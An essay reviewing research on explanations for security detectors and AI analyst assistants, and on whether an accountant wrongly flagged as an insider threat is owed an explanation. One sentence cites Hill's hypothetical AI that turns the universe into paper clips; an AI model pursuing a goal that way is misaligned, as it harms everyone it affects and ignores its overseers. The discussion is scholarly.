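The score made the analysts faster. The real explanations, taken together, slowed them down again and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. These explanations did no better than the placebos, even though Tree SHAP gives exact Shapley values for a random forest. But they tended to make analysts more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the largest losses in the table, though not significantly so.

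The analysts were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations, so they apparently noticed something was wrong, but they didn't pass on more purchases as a result. Asking analysts whether an explanation is good therefore can't show whether it improves their work.

The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in stages, so practice may have affected the results. They also reviewed mainly purchases that the model could not classify confidently, where explaining its score may help little. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the real review queue, and it treated all errors as equally costly. The later study's design is closer to the analysts' actual job, so its result deserves more weight.

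### An AI companion in a working SOC

Analysts may treat advice differently when real incidents depend on it. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts. They built a language-model companion that looks up records for an alert and drafts a report with a verdict. Six of the SOC's other analysts used it voluntarily on 108 alerts.

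At first the companion reported its findings as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup. They used the companion for only three alerts in the first four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the pages where the companion had found its information, and the analysts used it for the other 105 alerts over the next two months. Other changes, including new report layouts, probably contributed too. The screenshots gave analysts evidence about the event, which is what many of Mink and colleagues' practitioners had wanted, but did not explain the model's reasoning.

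Analysts reused at least some of the companion's text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. Most of the differences arose from the companion's "uncertain" verdicts. It gave this verdict on 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunneling service, which students at a university might well set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no tool that could have provided that information.

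In all seven outright disagreements, the companion labeled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One was a clear mistake by the companion. The alert mentioned malware as background, and the companion reported it as if it were on the user's machine. Banstola and colleagues consider the other six to be judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the question was mainly whether an attempt from a reputable cloud provider's address counts as malicious.

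These analysts overruled some of the companion's malicious verdicts, but they didn't close as malicious any of the 38 alerts it called benign. This fits the pattern in Microsoft's trial, but it would also be expected if the companion was right about all 38. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody independently checked the verdicts. Banstola and colleagues see the disagreements as a sign that analysts don't trust the companion blindly, which is fair for malicious verdicts but unproven for benign ones.

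On 26 alerts, the analyst also deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. That may have been justified when the analyst knew more, but anyone who later disputes the decision would read a more confident account than the system produced.

### Experiments that vary only the explanation

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment has to give people the same advice with and without it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 240 people who judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate by leading them to follow the AI more, but people got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

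Following an AI more often can raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 75. People who follow 70% of its advice, but can't tell which advice is good, get 52.5 of those 75 cases right on average. They also get 7.5 of the other 25 right by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 60. If an explanation persuades them to follow 80%, the total rises to 65, but they now correct only 5 of the AI's 25 mistakes. Overall accuracy improves, but fewer of the people whose cases the AI got wrong, including the accountant, get a correct decision.

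Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions but adding explanations did not improve them further. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested several types of explanation. Participants without AI experience switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice only somewhat more often (51.0% of the time) than they switched from a correct first answer to wrong advice (40.2%). Participants with AI experience were misled less often but also accepted correct advice less often.

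Similar experiments in security are small. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 students triage simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence display, 71% with a written reason, 78% with a counterfactual and 82% with a confidence display plus an optional written reason. Written reasons were the fastest, but novices trusted them too much. Counterfactuals took about 4.5 seconds longer per alert and required more effort. The results suggest that analysts do better when they can test the system's logic, but each person judged only four alerts per style, and Rajhans works for a security vendor. Every alert also came with an explanation, so the study can't show that any of the styles is better than a verdict alone.

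The assistant in *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) gives no verdict. It selects relevant information about an alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. The gains could come from the selection of information rather than the explanations, and experienced analysts may already know where to look.

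*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that may reconcile some of these results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An analyst can check a link to a fake domain in seconds but has no similarly quick way to check a claim of "no evidence of phishing". People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it.

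The literature lacks an experiment in which professional analysts see right and wrong verdicts on real alerts, some with a reason and some without. Thurner and colleagues call for something close to this. The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* had a suitable design because it varied the type of explanation, including none, separately from whether the AI was right. Developers still rely heavily on technical measures. Kumar and Thing report that EXP-SEC, their framework for SOC analysts, beats xNIDS on measures of how well it identifies groups of related features, but those measures don't show whether analysts decide better after reading the explanations.

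### What a human reviewer adds

Organizations often defend an opaque system by saying that a person makes the final decision. The evidence supports a weak version of this defence. Reviewers do overturn some wrong accusations, and they can do so without understanding the model when they have information it lacks. The analyst who finds the accountant's travel booking doesn't need to know how the detector weighed her laptop, and the university's analysts didn't need to know why the companion flagged a tunnel as suspicious.

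But a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the detector was right. In Microsoft's trial, analysts confirmed 54% of the agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts. Analysts without the agent did about as badly on the same emails, so the agent may not have caused the errors. If reviewers of lockouts did no better, more than half of the innocent people a detector flagged would stay locked out after review. Reviewing logins is a different task from reviewing emails, so the real figure could be much lower or higher.

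No experiment covered here shows that explanations help professional analysts reject wrong verdicts, and an explanation may even make a mistaken reviewer more confident. Reviewers probably have a greater need for records the detector didn't use, enough time to look at them, and permission to overrule the system without being penalized. An analyst whose SOC counts closed tickets has a reason not to look for additional records, such as a travel booking.

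An organization that relies on human review should also measure how well it works, whatever the law requires. It could plant a few wrong verdicts in the queue, as Bono did, including both false alarms and missed threats, and count how many the analysts catch. If they catch half, the organization knows roughly how much human review protects the accountant.

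## Is a person harmed by an automated decision owed an explanation?

A company can plant errors to measure how many innocent people its reviewers fail to clear, but this doesn't help an employee who is one of them. Suppose the accountant is back from her trip and has been copying client files for her company's auditors. The company also uses a model to look for insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access. One Monday the model gives her activity over the past month a score of 0.93. The system disables her account and sends her manager and human resources a report headed "possible insider threat", which gives the score but not what she did. Neither the security team nor the vendor, whose deep network combines several hundred features, can say why the score is high.

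### Three things the company could explain

If she asks the company to explain, her request could mean at least three things.

| What the company explains | What she might hear | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | It compares each employee's logins, downloads and messages with those of colleagues in similar jobs | Judge whether this is a sensible way to look for thieves |
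| The grounds in her case | It reacted to 3,000 client files copied to an external drive in one week | Show that the auditors asked for them |
| Why the company uses such a system | A former employee stole client data, and the board then approved the monitoring | Object to the monitoring itself |

In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) find that, for AI tools that assist judges, a general explanation of the system is of limited use to someone who wants to contest her own case, while a specific explanation of the decision is harder to get from an opaque model. The company can give its reasons for using the system without looking inside the network, but the accountant can't learn from them why it suspects her.

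### The argument for a right to explanation

The argument that the company owes her the grounds in her case goes roughly like this:

1. Losing her account and coming under suspicion is a serious burden.
2. She can contest this burden, or avoid it in future, only if she knows the grounds for it.
3. Nobody can get those grounds from the model.
4. It is wrong to place a serious burden on people who can neither contest nor avoid it.
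5. So the company wrongs her by acting on the score.

The argument doesn't depend on her innocence. A real thief could make the same complaint, just as a guilty defendant can object to a trial without a charge.

The first premise limits the argument to decisions that matter. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) notes that an explanation may be a luxury when little is at stake. For example, nobody owes the accountant a reason for a second password prompt. But the report to her manager is clearly serious, because restoring her account doesn't remove the suspicion.

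The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to leave unstated. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) offers one defense of it. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why, and a colleague, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify a measure it couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with an institution. This includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. The interest can justify a right to an explanation when the institution is hierarchical and people can't reasonably avoid it. The accountant could resign, but Vredenburgh also counts private institutions as unavoidable if they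 distribute goods that people can hardly do without, which plausibly include jobs.

Because a right must also not be too burdensome to fulfill, Vredenburgh defends a more modest right than the numbered argument suggests. Decision-makers owe people the general rules behind their decisions, the reasons for those rules, and free help from an expert, but usually not a detailed account of each case. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian program that sent people notices of welfare debts. It assumed that everyone earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it overestimated what seasonal workers had earned in months without work. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct their notices without knowing how the program had processed their individual cases.

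Unlike the program, a deep network has no simple rule to publicize. Vredenburgh suggests using a surrogate whose outputs match the network's, but the VPN detector's surrogate tree showed that such a match can mislead. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may allow only inaccurate explanations. If such a system causes serious harm and people can't learn how to comply with its rules, using it violates the right. By this standard, the company probably shouldn't have let its network lock anyone out.

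Obeying the rule against stealing client data gives the accountant no reliable way to avoid being locked out. She obeyed it, and the system locked her out anyway for something that only resembled theft. So it is not enough for the company to reply that she knows the rule and that the detector only looks for evidence of who has broken it.

### Explanations owed to everyone

Strandburg (2019) writes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the debate has focused on explanations for the people a decision affects, and that some scholars want more emphasis on public accountability. Lazar develops a theory with this emphasis in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, a preprint of the 2024 paper *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*.

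Lazar writes about power, the ability to shape other people's prospects and options when they can't do the same to you. He argues that using power for good ends is not normally enough to justify it. The powerful must also have the community's authorization and follow proper procedures, which include letting people see the evidence against them and mount a defense. Community members must be able to find out whether these conditions hold. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. When a stranger orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether he is a constable, so the town has failed to give its constables any real authority.

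In this theory, decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the community, and can often meet the duty by explaining the system as a whole, as long as they could explain any individual decision on request. Lazar would want to know what rules and evidence the system uses, who is responsible for it, and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. The accountant's colleagues might ask whether the detector reads private messages, or whether an equally accurate model would have flagged someone else.

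The theory fits governments better than employers. Lazar applies it to private companies, including online platforms, but it is less clear who would have to authorize a company's security department, since employees don't usually elect it. A good explanation of the system could also satisfy the whole workforce without telling the accountant why it flagged her. To find out, she would have to rely on Lazar's requirement that people can see the evidence against them.

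### Could she clear herself without knowing the grounds?

The second premise is too strong, because the accountant may be able to clear herself with facts about her own conduct. If the report said she had copied 3,000 client files to an external drive, she could show the auditors' request, whatever the model had reacted to. AUSPUBLAW makes a similar point about a driver filmed running a red light, for whom a description of the scene is explanation enough. The accountant needs to know the accusation and the evidence for it, which is different from knowing how the model works. The actual report gives her neither the accusation nor the evidence, so she has to guess which of a month's actions looked suspicious and be ready to defend them all.

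*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) distinguishes decisions that are wrong because of faulty or missing data from those based on bad reasoning. People can often correct the data if they know what the system used, but they need to know the system's reasoning to contest it.

Evidence may also be useless to someone who doesn't understand its significance. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint against the companies. But Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had grounds to complain, and would have needed to hear why the employers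 considered the test relevant.

Facts about her conduct may clear the accountant this time, but if the auditors return next month, the same copying could produce the same score. To avoid this, she would have to know what the model reacts to, and the company has a good reason not to tell her, because a real thief could use the information too. She therefore has a weaker claim than a loan applicant to information that would help her adapt, since a bank usually wants its applicants to become more creditworthy. The company could instead protect her by exempting her from automatic lockouts during an audit.

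### Would a counterfactual be enough?

The third premise also needs qualifying, because post hoc methods can produce grounds of some kind for any model. A counterfactual might show that the accountant would have scored below the threshold if she had copied 1,200 files instead of 3,000. Wachter and colleagues would accept this as an explanation.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, show how much such statements take for granted. A rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough may change jobs to get it. The lender could then reject her again because the model also counts how long she has been in her job. They identify four assumptions, all of which could fail for the accountant:

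- **The change corresponds to something she can do.** She can't copy fewer files without failing the auditors, and spreading the work over several evenings might raise her score for late logins.
- **The training data show which changes are small.** The program might treat 1,800 fewer files as a smaller change than two fewer late logins, although the late logins would be much easier for her to give up.
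- **Only this decision matters to her.** Following the advice could lower her risk score but damage her performance review.
- **The model is stable, moves in one direction and gives a yes-or-no result.** The vendor may retrain it next month, copying fewer files might not always lower the score, and a score just below the lockout threshold might still trigger a report.

Their more serious objection is that a counterfactual can hide the main reason for a decision. Programs that look for the easiest change skip factors a person can't change. If the score depended heavily on the accountant's nationality, the statement about 1,200 files could still be true, and she would wrongly conclude that the outcome had been under her control. US credit law instead requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, which can include factors the applicant can't change. This is closer to what an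 accused employee needs, since she wants to know the basis for the suspicion more than how to get a lower score next time.

The company would also have considerable control over the explanation, because many counterfactuals are true at once and it could choose the least embarrassing one. Even a well-meaning company would have to learn a lot about her life to know which one would help her. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox", because the company would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. This is especially a problem here, since she is already complaining about being watched.

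### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right. They consider three versions: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that power needs a justification citizens can reasonably accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They conclude that such a right is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want.

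Each objection has some force in the accountant's case. She doesn't need an explanation if the file logs clear her, she can't get one if the network is too complex, and a good investigator might protect her better than a list of features. Taylor (2023) similarly argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that supporters of a right to explanation want something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

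If the company can't explain the network's score, it can still decide not to act on it, or use a model that people can read. Similarly, a shop that can't find out what is in its sandwiches has to sell ones it can label. The objection that an explanation is impossible therefore succeeds only if a readable model would miss too many real thieves.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. However, nobody can identify these cases in advance, and they stay hidden without an explanation, so it is hard to know how rare they are. Rarity isn't always decisive either, since most people never need a defense lawyer and still have good reason to want a right to one.

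They also object that supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and natural science policy. This objection is fair against anyone who wants explanations only for automated decisions, but weaker against Vredenburgh, whose argument applies equally to opaque bureaucracies. Accusing a particular person of theft also differs from approving a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, because the accused is expected to respond and needs to know what to respond to.

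Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, criticize Vredenburgh's argument more narrowly. They argue that an explanation useful for self-advocacy must be reliable and independently checkable. These requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go. Self-advocacy alone therefore can't support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may still justify an explanation. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, had already based a right on trust.

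Looking for insider threats is plausibly open-ended, because nobody can list in advance everything a disloyal employee might do. Whether the accountant stole client data is a much narrower question. So the company could search for threats using criteria it can't put into words, and still refuse to accuse anyone until it can say what the evidence is.

### Is a false but plausible explanation worse than none?

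Suppose the vendor adds LIME, and the report now lists "large file transfers" and "late working hours". Her manager finds this convincing. But the network's decision depended mainly on her messages to a former colleague who works for a competitor.

According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, whether such an explanation has any value depends on its purpose. If it is meant to help correct errors, an unfaithful explanation is of little use, because the accountant will spend her time disputing features that hardly mattered. If it is meant to respect people as rational agents who take part in decisions about them, a plausible approximation may be enough. Supporters of this second view point out that nobody can inspect a judge's real motives either, and people contest the reasons in the judgment instead.

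The comparison with judges leaves out an important difference. An appeal court can overturn a verdict if it rejects the reasons the judgment depends on, whatever the judge's private motives were. When the accountant refutes LIME's list by showing the auditors' request, her score stays at 0.93 because it doesn't depend on that list.

The company could close this gap by promising to drop the accusation if she answers the stated grounds. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Wachter and colleagues, that a lender should honor a counterfactual as a promise even if its model has since changed. With such a promise, even an unfaithful explanation would give her a real chance to clear herself.

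Without one, a false explanation is probably worse than none. If a report gives no reasons, her manager can at least see that they are missing, whereas a plausible list of false reasons hides this. Lazar insists that an explanation must produce justified understanding, because feeling that you understand isn't enough. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt feel that they understand American politics. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that unfaithful explanations can make faulty systems look legitimate, for example by presenting a profiling system as unbiased while it sorts people by ethnicity.

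### Could review and compensation replace an explanation?

Buijsman argues that people must be able to explain the final decision but need not be able to explain the model. In one of his examples, a health insurer automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection. In another, a hospital system suggests tests for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, instead of diagnosing it, so doctors can use the test results to justify the diagnosis.

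The accountant's company could do something similar. A high score would trigger an investigation, but the investigator would not see the score, and the report to management would contain only evidence from the logs. The accountant would have no right to know how the network arrived at 0.93, much as Karlan and Kugelberg maintain. But the company could not report her until it had grounds that didn't depend on the score.

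This seems to be the best answer to the argument for a right, but it requires more than adding a reviewer to the existing system. The insurer automates only decisions in the customer's favor, while the accountant's company locks people out first and investigates later. An investigator who knows that the detector flagged every case is also not fully independent. In Microsoft's phishing trial, even professional analysts often confirmed false accusations.

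Compensation could cover the accountant's lost pay, and a written retraction could go to everyone who received the report. But both would reach only the people whom the review clears, and money can't undo every kind of harm. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between the suffering that a wrong verdict causes and the injustice of the verdict itself. They also discuss research in which people judged whether an authority valued them as members of the group by how it treated them. A payment without a reason might do little to reassure the accountant that she is valued.

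Even after a fair review and full compensation, she wouldn't know whether the model had flagged her for something the company shouldn't use, such as her nationality. Reviewing her case alone may never reveal this, but comparing many cases might. Vredenburgh suggests that the experts who advise people for free could also collect information from different cases. If a staff representative found that nine of the twelve employees cleared that year had recently returned from parental leave, the company would have to answer for the pattern, even if nobody could explain any individual score.

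## Can proven reliability take the place of an explanation?

The accountant's company might offer her a track record instead of an explanation. Suppose the vendor says that nine of every ten employees the detector reported last year were stealing data. If that is true, it may not seem to matter that nobody can say how the network arrives at its scores.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors already accept proven reliability in place of an explanation for some drugs. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize moods for half a century, although researchers still aren't sure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like this to argue that accuracy should take priority over explainability in medical AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on the subject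 and finds no consensus. It describes London as the figurehead of the camp that puts reliability first.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where theory is nearly complete and an engineer can explain why a bridge will hold. Medical theory has large gaps, and convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. When theory is this weak, testing whether a treatment works gives better evidence than explaining why it should. London argues that it would then be a "lethal prejudice" to choose a less accurate model because people can read it.

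London would require more than one good accuracy figure, though. Developers would have to test a model on the exact task it will perform, on several datasets and against current practice, and test it again as conditions change. The exact task matters because a model can be accurate at one task and misleading when used for another. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. Similarly, a detector trained on a company's past investigations may predict very reliably whom the company will suspect without reliably predicting who steals.

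Philosophers call a general version of this view computational reliabilism. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, for example from formal methods, performance measures and the competence of its developers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability is always relative to a particular task.

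This standard can be stricter than transparency. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom five are stealing data, and its detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flags four thieves and about 50 innocent people. That is excellent for choosing whom to look at first, since 54 employees picked at random would probably include no thief at all. But if the company accused everyone flagged, it would be wrong more than nine times in ten, even if everyone could read the model.

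### Attackers, drift and missing answers

A drug trial is informative because the disease will be much the same next year, but attackers change their methods in response to a detector. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection services and revise them until they are no longer detected. Antibiotic resistance is a fair medical parallel, except that bacteria can't test the drug beforehand. A trial of a detector therefore measures how well it catches attackers who haven't yet adapted to it.

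Harmless activity changes too, as companies hire people and replace software. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls this drift "permanent, partly adversarial" and notes that it affects both attacks and the harmless activity around them. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar objection from the medical debate, that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to ordinary practice, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists during training couldn't grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Security detectors have failed in similar ways outside their test data.

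Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can check whether a patient resembles the people in the training data, and that an explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. Both points are right. A security team can compare its network with the vendor's test data without knowing how the model reasons. But it would have to keep repeating the comparison, and each retrained version of the detector would need testing again, much as a new drug would. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes this point about medical AI, saying that randomized trials suit it less well than they suit drugs because it changes too quickly.

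The most serious difference is that a security team often never learns whether a decision was right. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) looks for drift in the data alone because performance measures are of limited use for malware. This check can show that files have changed, but not whether the verdicts on them are now wrong. Ndichu and colleagues found that the public datasets closest to real SOC alerts don't record what analysts decided about each alert, and a dataset that does is private. Analysts' decisions are also an imperfect record, since an attack that an analyst closes as harmless stays labelled that way.

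Random checks don't help much in finding missed attacks. If one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, an analyst who investigates 300 random events that raised no alert has about a 97% chance of finding nothing, even if the detector misses every attack. Planting simulated attacks works better, but it tests only the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

How much stays hidden depends on the decision.

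| Decision | How a mistake comes to light | Mistakes that tend to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked card payment | The customer confirms the purchase | Few, since fraud that gets through appears on the statement |
| Quarantined file | The owner asks for it, or an analyst examines it | Malware that nobody notices |
| Locked account | The owner proves her identity | Intruders who keep quiet |
| Insider-threat report | The employee refutes the suspicion, if she knows what it is | Innocent employees who can't refute it, and thieves nobody suspects |

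The last row gives a reason to doubt the vendor's figure of nine out of ten. Suppose the company reported 100 employees last year, of whom 60 were thieves and 40 were innocent. The reports gave no grounds, so only ten of the innocent employees cleared themselves. The company counts the other 90 reports as correct and tells the vendor that the detector is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. So for accusations, explanations help an organization find out whether its detector is reliable, and a track record compiled without them may be worth little. London's argument works much better for card payments.

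In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues think thorough testing should be the default, and that whether a tool also needs an explanation depends on its use. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, so that someone can recognize when the machine goes wrong. Explanations can also help developers discard an implausible model before they pay for a trial, which is roughly the use that has worked in network security.

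*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that a model can't save lives if nobody wants to use it. Security analysts can be just as reluctant. Staff at the university SOC hardly used an AI companion whose answers were correct but unsupported.

Even a sound overall figure may not apply to the accountant. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends basing trust on performance, but with developers reporting it separately for relevant groups of patients. A detector could be right about 95% of the staff it flags and still be wrong about most of those who work with auditors. No statistic can remove another difference between the accountant and a patient, who takes a drug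 for her own benefit and can usually refuse it.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

Human decisions are opaque too. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participants to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

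In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues use findings like this to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, since nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling with a brain scan. They don't oppose a right to explanation, but they think an algorithm should give the kind of reasons people give, such as which factors counted and how heavily. They also think the level of scrutiny should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.

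The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 with two arguments for a stricter standard. The first is that engineers can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can inspect and change a brain, so they bear more responsibility for it. For example, before the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people, an automatic system on a Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. What matters most is that the design relied so heavily on one sensor, and saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply leaves that out.

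Their second argument is that some networks' decisions have no humanlike reasons behind them. A network may base its decision on a complicated product of pixel values that matches no human concept. Any explanation in plain words would then be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful.

The first argument is convincing, but it mainly supports giving engineers and auditors access to the design, which would help the accountant little. The second bears more directly on her case. LIME could list weighted factors, but they might not be the right ones, so the vendor may be unable to meet even the modest standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose.

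Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people and AI systems are opaque in different ways. Hidden processes in people are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, so we roughly know what mistakes to expect, while those in AI systems vary widely and change fast. Hill's leading example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but there are less extreme examples in security. If an analyst distrusted the accountant because of a grudge, her colleagues would know to look for one, but few people would think to check whether a detector was reacting to a packet's time-to-live counter.

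Machines also have an advantage here. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that an algorithm treats identical cases alike, whereas two judges, or the same judge on two occasions, may treat them differently. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove if the law requires organizations to keep the process open to examination. An auditor can rerun the accountant's record through the detector with a different nationality and compare the scores, but can't test an analyst this way because she would remember the case.

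### What an analyst on a hunch can answer for

Suppose an analyst, rather than the network, had locked the account because something about the copying felt wrong. Her manager asks why, and she says that nobody in accounting needs 3,000 client files in a week. This may be a rationalization, as with the swapped photographs, but the manager can still question it. He can ask whether she checked for an audit and what would have changed her mind. If she ignores a director who copies as many files the next day, he can ask why.

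Giving a reason also tends to change people's later decisions. In follow-up experiments, participants who had explained the swapped choice kept choosing that face when they saw the pair again. A false reason for one decision can therefore become true of later ones, especially when colleagues complain about inconsistency. A post hoc explanation of a detector's output does not change how the detector decides later cases.

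None of this happens automatically. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which develops a checklist for judging SOC reports, includes a criticism of analysts who close an alert with a phrase like "this poses no issue" without giving concrete facts about the system. An organization that accepts such phrases gets little more explanation from its analysts than from a score.

The people who installed the detector can also answer for some things, including the evidence they had that it worked and what they allowed it to do, but they can't say why it flagged the accountant. An analyst who had only a feeling couldn't explain her suspicion either, and a sensible company wouldn't refer the accountant to human resources on that basis. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy whether a person or a machine makes them, so demanding transparency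 on that basis is not a double standard.

### Robbins: explain the decision or don't automate it

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) thinks the debate wrongly applies the requirement for an explanation to the decision-maker instead of the decision. He wants to know why his daughter hits her brother but not why she starts to dance, so the need for an explanation depends on what she does. Likewise, some decisions need an explanation because they can harm someone, whether a person or a machine makes them. Robbins advises identifying those decisions and not using opaque models to make them.

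He also sees a problem with using an explainable machine-learning model instead. An explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

The catch seems oversimplified, because people can often recognize a good reason that they couldn't have listed beforehand. An investigator couldn't write down every way to steal client data, but can see that sending the files to a competitor is a reason for suspicion and that being foreign is not. A programmer can also know that device age is an acceptable factor without knowing how much weight to give it. Robbins allows that a model might discover a new and valid factor, which people could then test and write into a program, but in security, attackers may have changed their methods by then.

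Robbins's main point holds despite this objection, and one of his examples shows where it applies. A bank's model flags a payment, and the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made it. He sees no need for an explanation here, since the customer makes the final decision and all that matters is whether the model performs well compared with the alternatives. That is reasonable, although it understates the trouble for a traveler with one card and no phone signal. The arrangement works because the bank wants to know whether the customer made the payment, and she can tell them. The accountant's first lockout, over the login from the hotel, was similar. The insider-threat report is different, because everyone agrees that she copied the files and the dispute is about why.

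### When there is no time to review

An attack may be over before anyone can look at it. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, can disable a machine within minutes. A system that has to wait for an analyst may respond too late to help. Robbins mentions a similar problem with automated cars, whose drivers may not regain awareness of the road in time to take over.

This is a good argument for acting before a person has reviewed the case, but a poor one for using a model that nobody can explain. Computing a feature attribution takes a couple of seconds at most with the methods compared earlier, and a program can read a path through a small tree almost instantly. Human judgment takes longer, but it can come after the action, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm rings and the fire service then finds out whether there was a fire.

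Urgency also justifies only the steps needed to stop the attack. Cutting the accountant's laptop off the network stops files from leaving it, but messaging her manager does not help stop the attack. Once the laptop is offline, the emergency is largely over, and the company needs another reason to keep her locked out on Tuesday. If nobody reviews the case until Thursday, the delay is due to a shortage of staff.

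Fast automatic responses carry their own risks. A single fault can lock out people at many organizations in one weekend, as one at Microsoft did, and an attacker who knows the system locks accounts automatically can trigger the lockouts on purpose to keep defenders out.

### When a reason would help an attacker

The company may also refuse to explain because a real thief would learn from the answer. If it tells the accountant that copying 3,000 files in a week triggered the report, a thief who hears this can copy fewer. Cinà and colleagues mention that explanations can also help someone work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

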